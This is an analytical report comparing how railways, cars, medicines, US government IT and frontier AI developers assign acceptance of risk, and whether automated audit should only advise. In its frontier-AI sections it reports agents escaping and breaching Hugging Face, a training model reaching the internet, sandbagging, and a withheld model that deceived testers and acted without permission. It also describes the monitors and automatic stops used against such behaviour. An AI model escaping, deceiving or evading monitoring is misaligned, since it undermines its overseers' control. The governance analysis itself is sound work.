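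The authorising official decides whether the system may operate. NIST defines an *authorizing official* as someone with authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official reads the assessment and the plans for repairs, consults the person or group responsible for risk across the agency, and then grants or refuses an authority to operate (ATO). She can attach conditions to an ATO and normally sets an expiry date.

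Suppose an assessor finds that a benefits agency's new payment system keeps incomplete records of who has viewed claimants' files. The official may still let the system start, because the old one is failing and claimants need their money, but require the agency to fix the record-keeping within 60 days. She then accepts the risk that someone will misuse the files in the meantime without leaving an adequate record.

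CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces a NIST requirement that a senior official authorise a system before it starts operating, whether the system is of low, moderate or high impact. A representative can run the process from day to day, but the official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk, even where a security breach would do little damage. In the American military's system for physical hazards, by contrast, more junior managers accept smaller risks.

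The authorising official also decides how independent the assessor must be, within the limits of law and policy. The framework allows the head of the operation that needs the system to serve as its authorising official. Someone in that position understands the harm a delay would do, but may want the system in service quickly and be too ready to accept an assessment by a close colleague.

The framework already allows a lot of automation. An agency can drop the expiry date if it monitors the system well enough, and software can give the official current evidence instead of a report every few years. The framework's eventual goal is to automate every part of the evidence package, although it recognises that some security measures need manual checks. It also refers to an automated authorisation decision when discussing how software might communicate an authorisation's conditions. But it holds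 the official responsible for explicitly understanding and accepting the risk of continued operation, which would make little sense if a machine had accepted that risk.

### How far the US government has automated authorisation

Obtaining an ATO often takes months, and both civilian and military agencies have tried to shorten the process. FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies share security assessments of cloud services, began a redesign called 20x in March 2025. Under 20x, cloud companies show that they achieve a set of security outcomes, using automated checks where possible, instead of describing every measure in long documents. In the 2025 pilots, FedRAMP's staff reviewed the evidence before granting an authorisation, and an agency that wanted to use the service still needed approval from its own authorising official.

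Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Acting Pentagon CIO Signing Off on New, Faster Cyber Rules for Contractors* describes the Software Fast Track, a plan proposed in April 2025 by Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer. Suppliers would upload inventories of their software's components, including one from an independent third party, and AI tools would review the data "instead of waiting for a human". If everything passed, Arrington said, the software would receive a provisional authorization to operate (ATO). She also wanted to abolish the Risk Management Framework.

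Taken literally, this would have allowed a product to be authorised on a machine's verdict, without any official considering that particular product. The department's later statements were more conventional. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) in June that the framework would remain "a structured process", with more automation and continuous monitoring. The DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), a presentation from July, shows an outside assessor first, then approval by the department, then continuous monitoring. The diagram separates approval from assessment, but it doesn't establish whether a person gives the approval.

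In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Executive Gov lists its five phases as design, build, test, onboard and operations, and its ten principles include automation and continuous monitoring. Neither of these principles requires a machine to accept risk, since monitoring software can alert an official that a system has become less secure and the official can decide whether to keep it running.

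By July 2026 the department was testing AI agents on parts of the ATO process. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the department's head of AI suggesting that generative AI could take over compliance tasks, so that people would not have to type out "massive pages of documents". This would save time, but an assessor would still need to test the security measures that the documents describe.

The Department of War's newest software rules, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, they treat code written by AI as unverified and require human review and approval when AI changes functions critical to security or safety. Development teams remain fully accountable for the code and must record in the evidence package which models they used to generate or test software. An official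 could then see, for example, that the same model had written and tested a program.

The Army has gone furthest in building an automated route to authorisation. On 23 October 2026 it opened Project Gatekeeper, where companies can submit code for Army software to test against the Army's security standards. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, described success as a company getting a "green check mark" within minutes and then quickly delivering its code (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The Army plans to add leading AI models to strengthen its security tools, combine their reports and help decide which faults to fix first.

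MeriTalk's *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval* reports that the platform would produce evidence for an ATO without replacing the authorising official's formal acceptance of risk. Chiulli drew this distinction a month before he described the check mark in a way that makes it sound like an authorisation. Keeping the two apart is practical because a company can use Gatekeeper before it has an Army customer, when nobody knows which mission the software will serve, what data it will hold or which networks it will connect to. A machine can establish at that stage that the code passed its tests, but there is no specific use whose risk anyone could accept.

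MeriTalk also reports that companies were to connect their own AI provider accounts to the platform. Unless the Army specifies the model and its instructions, a company might be able to try several models and submit the most favourable analysis. A railway company also chooses its own assessor, but a national body normally has to accredit or recognise that assessor first.

None of these programmes appears to let a machine grant even a provisional authorisation. Arrington's speech came closest. In a reasonable version of her idea, an official could decide in advance that any product that passes a specified set of tests may run for 30 days on an isolated network with no real data. Medical-device managers write policies of this kind. A rule that allowed the same products onto any military network would be much harder to defend, because the consequences of a missed fault would depend on facts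 that the official had never considered.

### Where the four regimes differ

| Question | European railways | Cars under ISO 26262 | EU medicines | US government IT |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who assesses? | An independent assessment body, which the proposer usually appoints | An assessor, with more independence required at higher ASILs | Laboratory, production and quality staff, and then the Qualified Person | An assessor, with the authorising official setting the required independence |
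| What verdicts are possible? | No fixed list; the report contains failures to comply, recommendations and conclusions | Accept, accept with conditions or reject | Certify the batch or withhold certification | Findings, their severity and recommended repairs |
| Who signs? | The proposer | The person responsible for release | The Qualified Person for each batch, after a regulator has accepted the medicine's general risks | The authorising official |
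| Can the signatory delegate? | The company can presumably choose who signs but keeps the responsibility | The company chooses the responsible person | Many checks, but only a Qualified Person may certify | Preparatory work, but not the acceptance of risk |
| Does a refusal bind the owner? | No, but the proposer must justify any disagreement in writing | Yes, if the company wants to comply with the standard | Yes, by law | No, the official may accept the risk |
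| Must the signatory be technically qualified? | The regulation sets no qualification | The standard reserves the role for no profession | Yes, by law | No, the role depends on seniority and authority |

A binding refusal is easiest to justify in medicines. The regulator has already approved the specification, so the Qualified Person mostly has to decide whether the batch matches it, and the manufacturer can often make another batch. In government IT, refusing to start a payment system also harms people, and the security assessor isn't responsible for getting claimants their money, so it makes sense for the authorising official to be able to proceed despite an adverse finding.

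The same reasoning is harder to accept in railways, where the proposer may have a commercial interest in disagreeing with its assessor. Having to write down its reasons won't stop a determined company, but it gives a regulator or accident investigator a record to use. An automated block with a recorded override would work in much the same way. If nobody could override the block, the software would have more power than a human assessor has in either railways or government IT.

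The rules on qualifications reflect what the signatory has to decide. A pharmacist can recognise that an odd test result casts doubt on a whole batch, whereas a senior government official may know little about encryption but can find money for repairs or keep an old system running for another month. The official's lack of expertise matters less while a competent human assessor is responsible for the report. If software took over the assessor's work in government IT, there might be no technically qualified person left to review the system before the official signed. In medicines, the Qualified Person would still be there, but she would also need to know enough about the software to tell when its report was wrong.

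## Who decides on release at frontier AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Each largely decides for itself whether a new model's remaining risk is acceptable, and each has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

OpenAI sets out its process in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those in California and the European Union. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy and identifies who makes the decisions. When OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

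### Risk tiers

The Governance Framework applies to risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better than tests beforehand. For the other categories it uses three tiers:

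| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | The model helps no more than public sources do, or gives material help with known methods | It adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | It completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | It gives small groups substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | It roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection |
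| 3 | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production of a threat without human help | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading control |

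For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, tiers 2 and 3 closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and even during development for a Critical model.

A tier describes what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. Suppose criminals try 10,000 times to get a model's help with an attack, and the safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, so about 100 succeed. If OpenAI offers the model to ten times as many people and the attempts rise in proportion, about 1,000 succeed, although the model is still in the same tier.

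OpenAI judges the remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm and by whether the safeguards are sufficient. It sets no numerical limit, such as the one failure per billion operating hours used for European railways. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that risk tiers can help developers, regulators and the public deliberate about acceptable risk but cannot replace that deliberation.

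### Safety margins and the written justification

OpenAI treats a capability test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It took this precaution more than three weeks before *Path to Astra*, its post of 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. The American military has a similar rule for software, under which a missing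 analysis counts as a risk in itself.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. Unlike the military's system, which forbids no level of risk outright, this rule sets a limit, but its strictness depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what is acceptable.

When OpenAI finds a risk acceptable, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For models under the EU's AI Act, it commits to reassess the risk and update its published report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Further training might have made the model more capable, for example, or a serious incident might have exposed a weakness.

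OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules.

Under GitHub's rule, new code cancels an approval, but OpenAI makes no commitment to withdraw a model while it reassesses the risk. The model can therefore stay in use when the original reasons for releasing it are in doubt. Software could detect some of the conditions for reassessment, such as a new version of the model, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change was material.

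### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence before each deployment that the Preparedness Framework covers. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. He can decide without the SAG, so the group cannot stop a release by withholding its advice.

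The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A reversal before release could prevent harm altogether, while a later one might cut off access to the model but could not undo an attack already carried out with its help.

The SAG has much less power than NASA's technical authorities, whose agreement a manager needs. It is also less independent, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair to renewable one-year terms. A member who often objects may not be reappointed. However, this arrangement makes clear who is accountable for the release. The authorising official for a government computer system can also proceed despite an adverse assessment, but usually has less to gain from doing so than the head of a company competing for customers.

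How much risk OpenAI accepts can also depend on its competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use another. But if several companies adopted the same rule, they could lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly above the least careful company.

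OpenAI reorganised in July 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the company's safety teams would answer to a vice president in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work would have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Involving safety staff early can make a model safer, because engineers can still change it. However, the Columbia investigators wanted to separate technical judgement from responsibility for the schedule, and this reorganisation seems to combine them.

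According to the blogger Goryachev (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, OpenAI also dissolved the Preparedness team that tested its models for dangerous abilities, and senior staff in several other teams took over the work. If so, the SAG matters more, because it has to bring all the results together.

### The EU's rule and the other developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must define in advance how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers and a safety margin. They may go ahead with development or release only if they find the risks acceptable, but each developer sets its own acceptable level.

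Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the process is adequate. OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary, while a separate American company is responsible for complying with California's law. Neither assignment identifies the individual who accepts a risk, and the Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for that.

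Other developers have divided the decision differently. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework required an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a critical level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

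Requiring two people or a committee to agree makes it harder for one executive to approve a model without proper scrutiny, but it can make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. All three companies left the decision to their own people.

### What automated evidence can set in motion

Before a covered deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests that approximate a dangerous ability, such as troubleshooting the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. It decides in advance what score would mean that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can request slower investigations by human experts, laboratories or outside evaluators.

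The SAG weighs the score against other evidence, including the quality of the test, and the score alone doesn't decide whether a model is released. But it can determine how closely people look at the model. If a model scores 52 and the warning level is 60, the SAG may conclude that no further action is necessary, even if the model would have scored 65 with better tools. A low probability estimate in a military programme has a similar effect.

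A model might also deliberately underperform, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. The company plans to find a way to draw out the model's full ability, or else assume a cautious upper bound on it.

AI systems have more influence over training, where they audit other models while those models work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, software first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

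According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI staff have 30 minutes after an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary to determine whether it is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff make the decision, but after an alert from the AI auditor they need a reason to continue. Software acts alone in a narrower case, reported in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), where work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

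OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. Even a perfect automated auditor would have missed the attack, because people had left the model out of its scope. People may be tempted to leave models out again, because the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

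OpenAI later replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test.

An incident in September was better evidence, because OpenAI had not chosen it in advance. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The pause went well beyond the one training run that had triggered the alert.

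### Safety cases before training continues

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring people to justify risks earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, like the one the FDA recommends for infusion pumps. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because new abilities can emerge in each generation of models and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

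A safety case for a training run might include the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The evidence could include repeated attempts by other models to break out, and the case would also need reasons to believe that those attempts covered every plausible route. As September's incident shows, a single overlooked network setting is enough to make the claim false.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards. Agents and people would both check the training data, and graders would penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. A test score could then stop a training run by rule, though people would still choose the threshold. This goes further than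 the scores in the Preparedness Framework. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision did not rest with one level of management. The research lead and the chief scientist are also responsible for making progress on the model, so their approval is a weaker safeguard than approval from people with no stake in the run. The guidelines allow for dissent through exercises in which staff imagine how a run could go wrong. These exercises could help if the approvers have to answer the objections, as NASA's managers do when someone formally dissents.

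OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This sounds weaker than the Preparedness Framework, under which the SAG reviews every covered deployment, but it may not be a real change, since some of these reviews concern research rather than deployment.

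OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that the company announced the rewrite in August because the document no longer suited the systems it was building.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, that in tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. A model with these faults would be a poor audit agent because it might report a test it never ran.

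The Preparedness Framework does not clearly determine what should happen to such a model. The framework mainly tracks dangerous abilities, and a model can become less honest without becoming better at cyberattacks. But OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in some highly capable models, so the results could have counted against release on those grounds. They could also have led OpenAI to make an ordinary product decision that the model was not good enough.

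OpenAI's explanations fit either reading. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business and that the model would not have been good for users. In November the company cited the decision as an example of holding back a model when more time is needed to meet its safety standards. OpenAI hopes to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model.

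Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated would have made the decision. OpenAI appears not to have disclosed who did, whether the SAG recommended it, or what scores would have been good enough. Outsiders cannot tell, then, whether the model failed a fixed standard or executives weighed its faults against the disadvantages of skipping a release. The difference would matter if a later model had similar faults but offered a large commercial advantage.

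The case is still good evidence that internal tests can change a release decision. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI accepts risk, because nobody has to accept the risk of a model that stays unreleased.

### What outside auditors can do

Under both of OpenAI's frameworks, outside experts supply evidence and opinions. OpenAI decides when a deployment warrants involving them, and its Safety Advisory Group considers their work alongside the company's own tests. The experts cannot certify a model on the company's behalf or block its release.

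California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on new frontier models, including how much outside evaluators took part. The act does not give those evaluators a veto. Government can sometimes influence release more directly. Engadget mentions that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the US government approved it.

OpenAI has since given some auditors closer access. It announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, a way to resolve disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company may see problems they would miss if they were given only selected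 documents. If they can publish what they find, they could put pressure on OpenAI even without the power to stop a release.

Common standards would make such audits easier to compare. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. The proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

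OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

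One difficulty is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. A second model that gives the whole passage the same probability but divides it into 800 pieces has a perplexity of about 18. The second model would look much less capable, although it predicts the passage equally well.

OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. An auditor would need access to that code and a common way of counting before certifying that a model was within the limit. To block a model that exceeded the limit, the auditor would also need authority from a law or a contract.

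## The view that automated audit should only advise

Supporters of advice-only audit would put AI auditors in the same position as OpenAI's outside experts, who can give the company evidence and opinions but cannot stop a release. An audit agent would record findings and request evidence, and a person would decide everything else, including whether a finding matters. European railways already treat human assessors much like this, since a train operator can reject an assessor's conclusions if it justifies its disagreement in writing. It would be odd to give software more power than a qualified professional without good evidence to justify it.

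### Why a machine might only advise

An audit agent often lacks the information to judge how much harm a fault would do. The code may show that a web page will sometimes display an out-of-date bank balance, but not whether the page is a mock-up for a meeting or something people check before they pay their rent. By default, Anthropic's Code Review grades bugs as if the code were going into production, but Anthropic suggests that teams working on prototypes or documentation might want a much narrower definition of an important bug.

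People can write down some of the missing context. In an example from Anthropic's training material, an insurer adds a claims-status panel to its website. The agent objects that the panel requests fresh data every time it redraws, although the written plan requires it to store the data because the older system behind the website allows only 50 requests a second. A reviewer who looked only at the changed code would probably have missed this problem. But the agent could take the limit into account only because somebody had put it in the plan, and nobody writes down everything that affects how much harm a fault would do.

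Human reviewers can lack context too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviews the code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Claude, the company's AI model, writes roughly 90% of that code, and the team claims that nobody has a complete mental model of it. An engineer without one may struggle to correct an agent about how the code behaves, but she may still know far more than the agent about the customers who use it.

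Making merges depend on the agent's verdict could also lead an author in a hurry to work on getting its approval instead of improving the software. She might make a pointless change because it is quicker than arguing, or persuade her team to define important bugs more narrowly.

The Claude Code team, which lets findings block a merge, has seen something similar. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's account, one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a night. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so it was finding old bugs a few at a time. AI authors make this worse because they act on every minor comment, and each repair can lead to another review.

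The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The case shows that a block can create a lot of work, though some of those old bugs may have been worth fixing. The team solved most of the problem without removing the block.

The third argument is that a person who must approve a change, and answer for it, has a reason to read the findings. If the agent could approve the change itself, she might reasonably leave the findings to it. However, she may never see some of them. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent can fix a reviewer's finding before the pull request's author returns to it. This saves time if the finding is a typing mistake, but a more serious finding might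 have made the author reconsider her whole approach.

A human reviewer may also have too much to read. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, a full working day for more than 600 people. Advice-only audit is much easier to defend where people have time to consider the advice.

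### How Anthropic's Code Review works

A team can have Code Review check a pull request once, after every new addition, or only on request. Its agents search for bugs in parallel, and later steps try to disprove each suspected bug. @IT reports that in the version the Claude Code team uses, separate agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system posts it only if enough of them agree.

The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches each one to the relevant line of code. Anthropic's three labels are "important" for a bug that someone should fix before merging, "nit" for a minor issue and "pre-existing" for a bug that was in the code before the change. The tool also explains why it flagged each finding and how it checked the problem, so a developer can examine the reasoning before acting.

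Anthropic gives two examples of what this can achieve. In one, an engineer changed a single line in a service already in use, and the tool warned that the change would stop the service from authenticating users. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. In the other, the tool reviewed a change to the encryption in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found an older bug in nearby code that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. These examples show that advice can prevent harm when somebody acts on it, but Anthropic chose them, so we can't tell from them how often the tool is this useful.

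A developer can fix a finding, ignore it, or dismiss it by marking its comment thread as resolved. She can also rate it with a thumbs up or down, and Anthropic uses these ratings to improve the tool. The tool does not answer replies to its comments.

Approval stays with a person only if the team configures GitHub that way, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number. Anthropic recommends requiring approval from a code owner, who is responsible for a particular part of the software, and making sure that every code owner is a person. It also advises teams to keep the owners' login credentials away from agents, which could otherwise approve changes in a person's name.

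### How an organisation can build its own block

An organisation can use the severity count at the end of Code Review's report to block merges. A count of `{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 0}` means two important bugs, one minor issue and no older bugs. A program that refuses any merge with an important bug would stop this merge.

The bug in TrueNAS was older, so it would presumably have counted as "pre-existing", and a program that checked only for important bugs would have ignored it. Ignoring it may be fair to the author, who didn't cause the bug, but somebody still has to deal with it.

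A missing count is also different from a count of zero. Code Review skips a pull request when the organisation reaches its monthly spending limit, and it doesn't automatically review changes from a fork, which is a separate copy of the project. The program should therefore hold a change with no count until someone arranges a review. The organisation also needs to let an authorised person override the block.

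### What Anthropic's figures measure

When Anthropic launched Code Review on 9 March 2026, it reported that 16% of its own pull requests had received substantive review comments before it used the tool, and 54% did afterwards. These figures don't measure how many bugs the comments identified or how many of those bugs were fixed, and the announcement doesn't define "substantive".

The tool reported findings on 84% of large pull requests, those with more than 1,000 changed lines, and averaged 7.5 issues on each. On small ones, with fewer than 50 lines, it reported findings on 31% and averaged 0.5 issues. Large changes offer more opportunities for mistakes, but the tool reported fewer issues per line in them, with under 0.75 per 100 lines compared with more than one in small changes. Large changes may contain more simple, repetitive code, or the agents may miss more in them. It is unclear from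 these figures which explanation is right.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that the tool raises few false alarms, although the figure leaves out any mistaken findings that engineers ignored without marking. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed. Suppose a program contains 1,000 bugs and a reviewer reports 200 findings, of which 199 are right. Only 0.5% of its findings are wrong, but it has missed 801 bugs. A reviewer could lower this error rate by reporting only the most obvious bugs.

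Cat Wu, who works on the product at Anthropic, told the technology publisher O'Reilly that her team had measured what share of bugs the tool finds at different levels of thoroughness and chosen a level where the share was very high. The launch announcement does not include the figure.

The blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes one developer's logs, in which a second AI model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is a small, uncontrolled sample, and the second model may have been wrong in some cases. But even if half of those 29 were false alarms, Claude would have missed a serious bug in more than a quarter of the changes. So even when the tool only advises, a person who treats a clean review as proof that a change is safe could make a bad decision.

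### What has changed since March 2026

Code Review started as a research preview. By November it was generally available, and teams could choose a quick, standard or deep review for each repository, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). According to Anthropic's documentation from October, the tool still never blocks a merge by itself, though it now retries some interrupted reviews.

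Anthropic has moved further from advice-only audit in its other products. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a separate agent, launched as a test version in November, that can approve changes under a policy the customer writes. The policy can rely on Code Review's findings, which may then inform the agent's decision without a person reading them. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company as acknowledging that "most teams want a person to approve every change".

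Anthropic doesn't limit AI to advice in its own work either. Clinton describes human engineers as "owning final approval" in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. But Wang explains that on the Claude Code team, software sorts changes by risk and lets some merge without a human approver.

Wang also reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked these figures. Even if they are right, they are poor evidence for what advice alone can achieve, because they come from a process with automatic blocks and gradual releases.

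### The Ministry of Justice's rule

The UK's Ministry of Justice has adopted a clear version of advice-only audit. In *Copilot Code Reviews*, guidance from its staff identity service, the ministry tells developers that Copilot automatically reviews their pull requests but does not replace human review, security review, testing or responsibility for the quality of the code. Developers decide whether each suggestion applies and do not need Copilot's approval to merge, although GitHub now lets administrators give that approval formal effect.

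The ministry asks developers to resolve each comment or "respond with justification where appropriate". This is sensible for suggestions about readability, but the same rule covers security concerns. A developer could resolve a warning about exposed personal data without giving a reason, and a later investigator would not know whether she had checked it.

The ministry also expects Copilot to reduce human reviewers' effort. That could weaken the rule, because a reviewer who relies on Copilot to find bugs may look less carefully for the ones it missed. The guidance acknowledges that Copilot's coverage can vary with the size and content of a change.

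### Whether people can simply ignore the advice

The main objection to advice-only audit is that people can ignore it without explaining why. Augment Code, a company that sells AI coding tools, describes a hypothetical case in which an automated reviewer correctly flags a bug, but the change's author moves on to other work and the change merges anyway. Months later the same bug appears elsewhere, and the author's colleagues ignore the warning too. Code Review's default settings would not prevent this, though Augment Code has a commercial interest in pointing out the weaknesses of a competitor's product.

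Supporters of advice-only audit can reply that an organisation should require a written response to every serious finding. The change's author would have to explain how she had fixed the problem, why the finding was wrong, or why the change should go ahead despite the problem. In the last case she would be proposing to accept a risk, so the person entitled to accept that risk should write or sign the response.

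In the invented pump example, the audit agent found that nobody had tested the new alarm on a low battery. If the agent could only advise, the safety director could release the software without the test. But she would have to sign a statement that she was releasing a medical alarm without knowing whether it worked on a low battery, and many people would order the test rather than sign that.

This rule is a weak kind of block if the change cannot merge until someone responds. The agent does not judge whether the response is good enough, so a person still makes the decision. According to @IT, the Claude Code team uses a similar rule, under which each finding blocks a merge until someone fixes it or resolves its thread with a reason. The team also studies whether people fixed the problem, called the finding wrong, said the behaviour was intentional or judged it acceptable. These responses could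 give a better estimate of false alarms than optional ratings do, because people must respond to every finding.

Requiring a written response answers the objection that nobody has to give a reason, but it doesn't guarantee a good reason. An author under pressure can write "not a problem" and merge the change. This weakness may be acceptable for most software, since the team can undo a bad change. It is harder to accept in software for a pump that could injure a patient before anyone reads the response.

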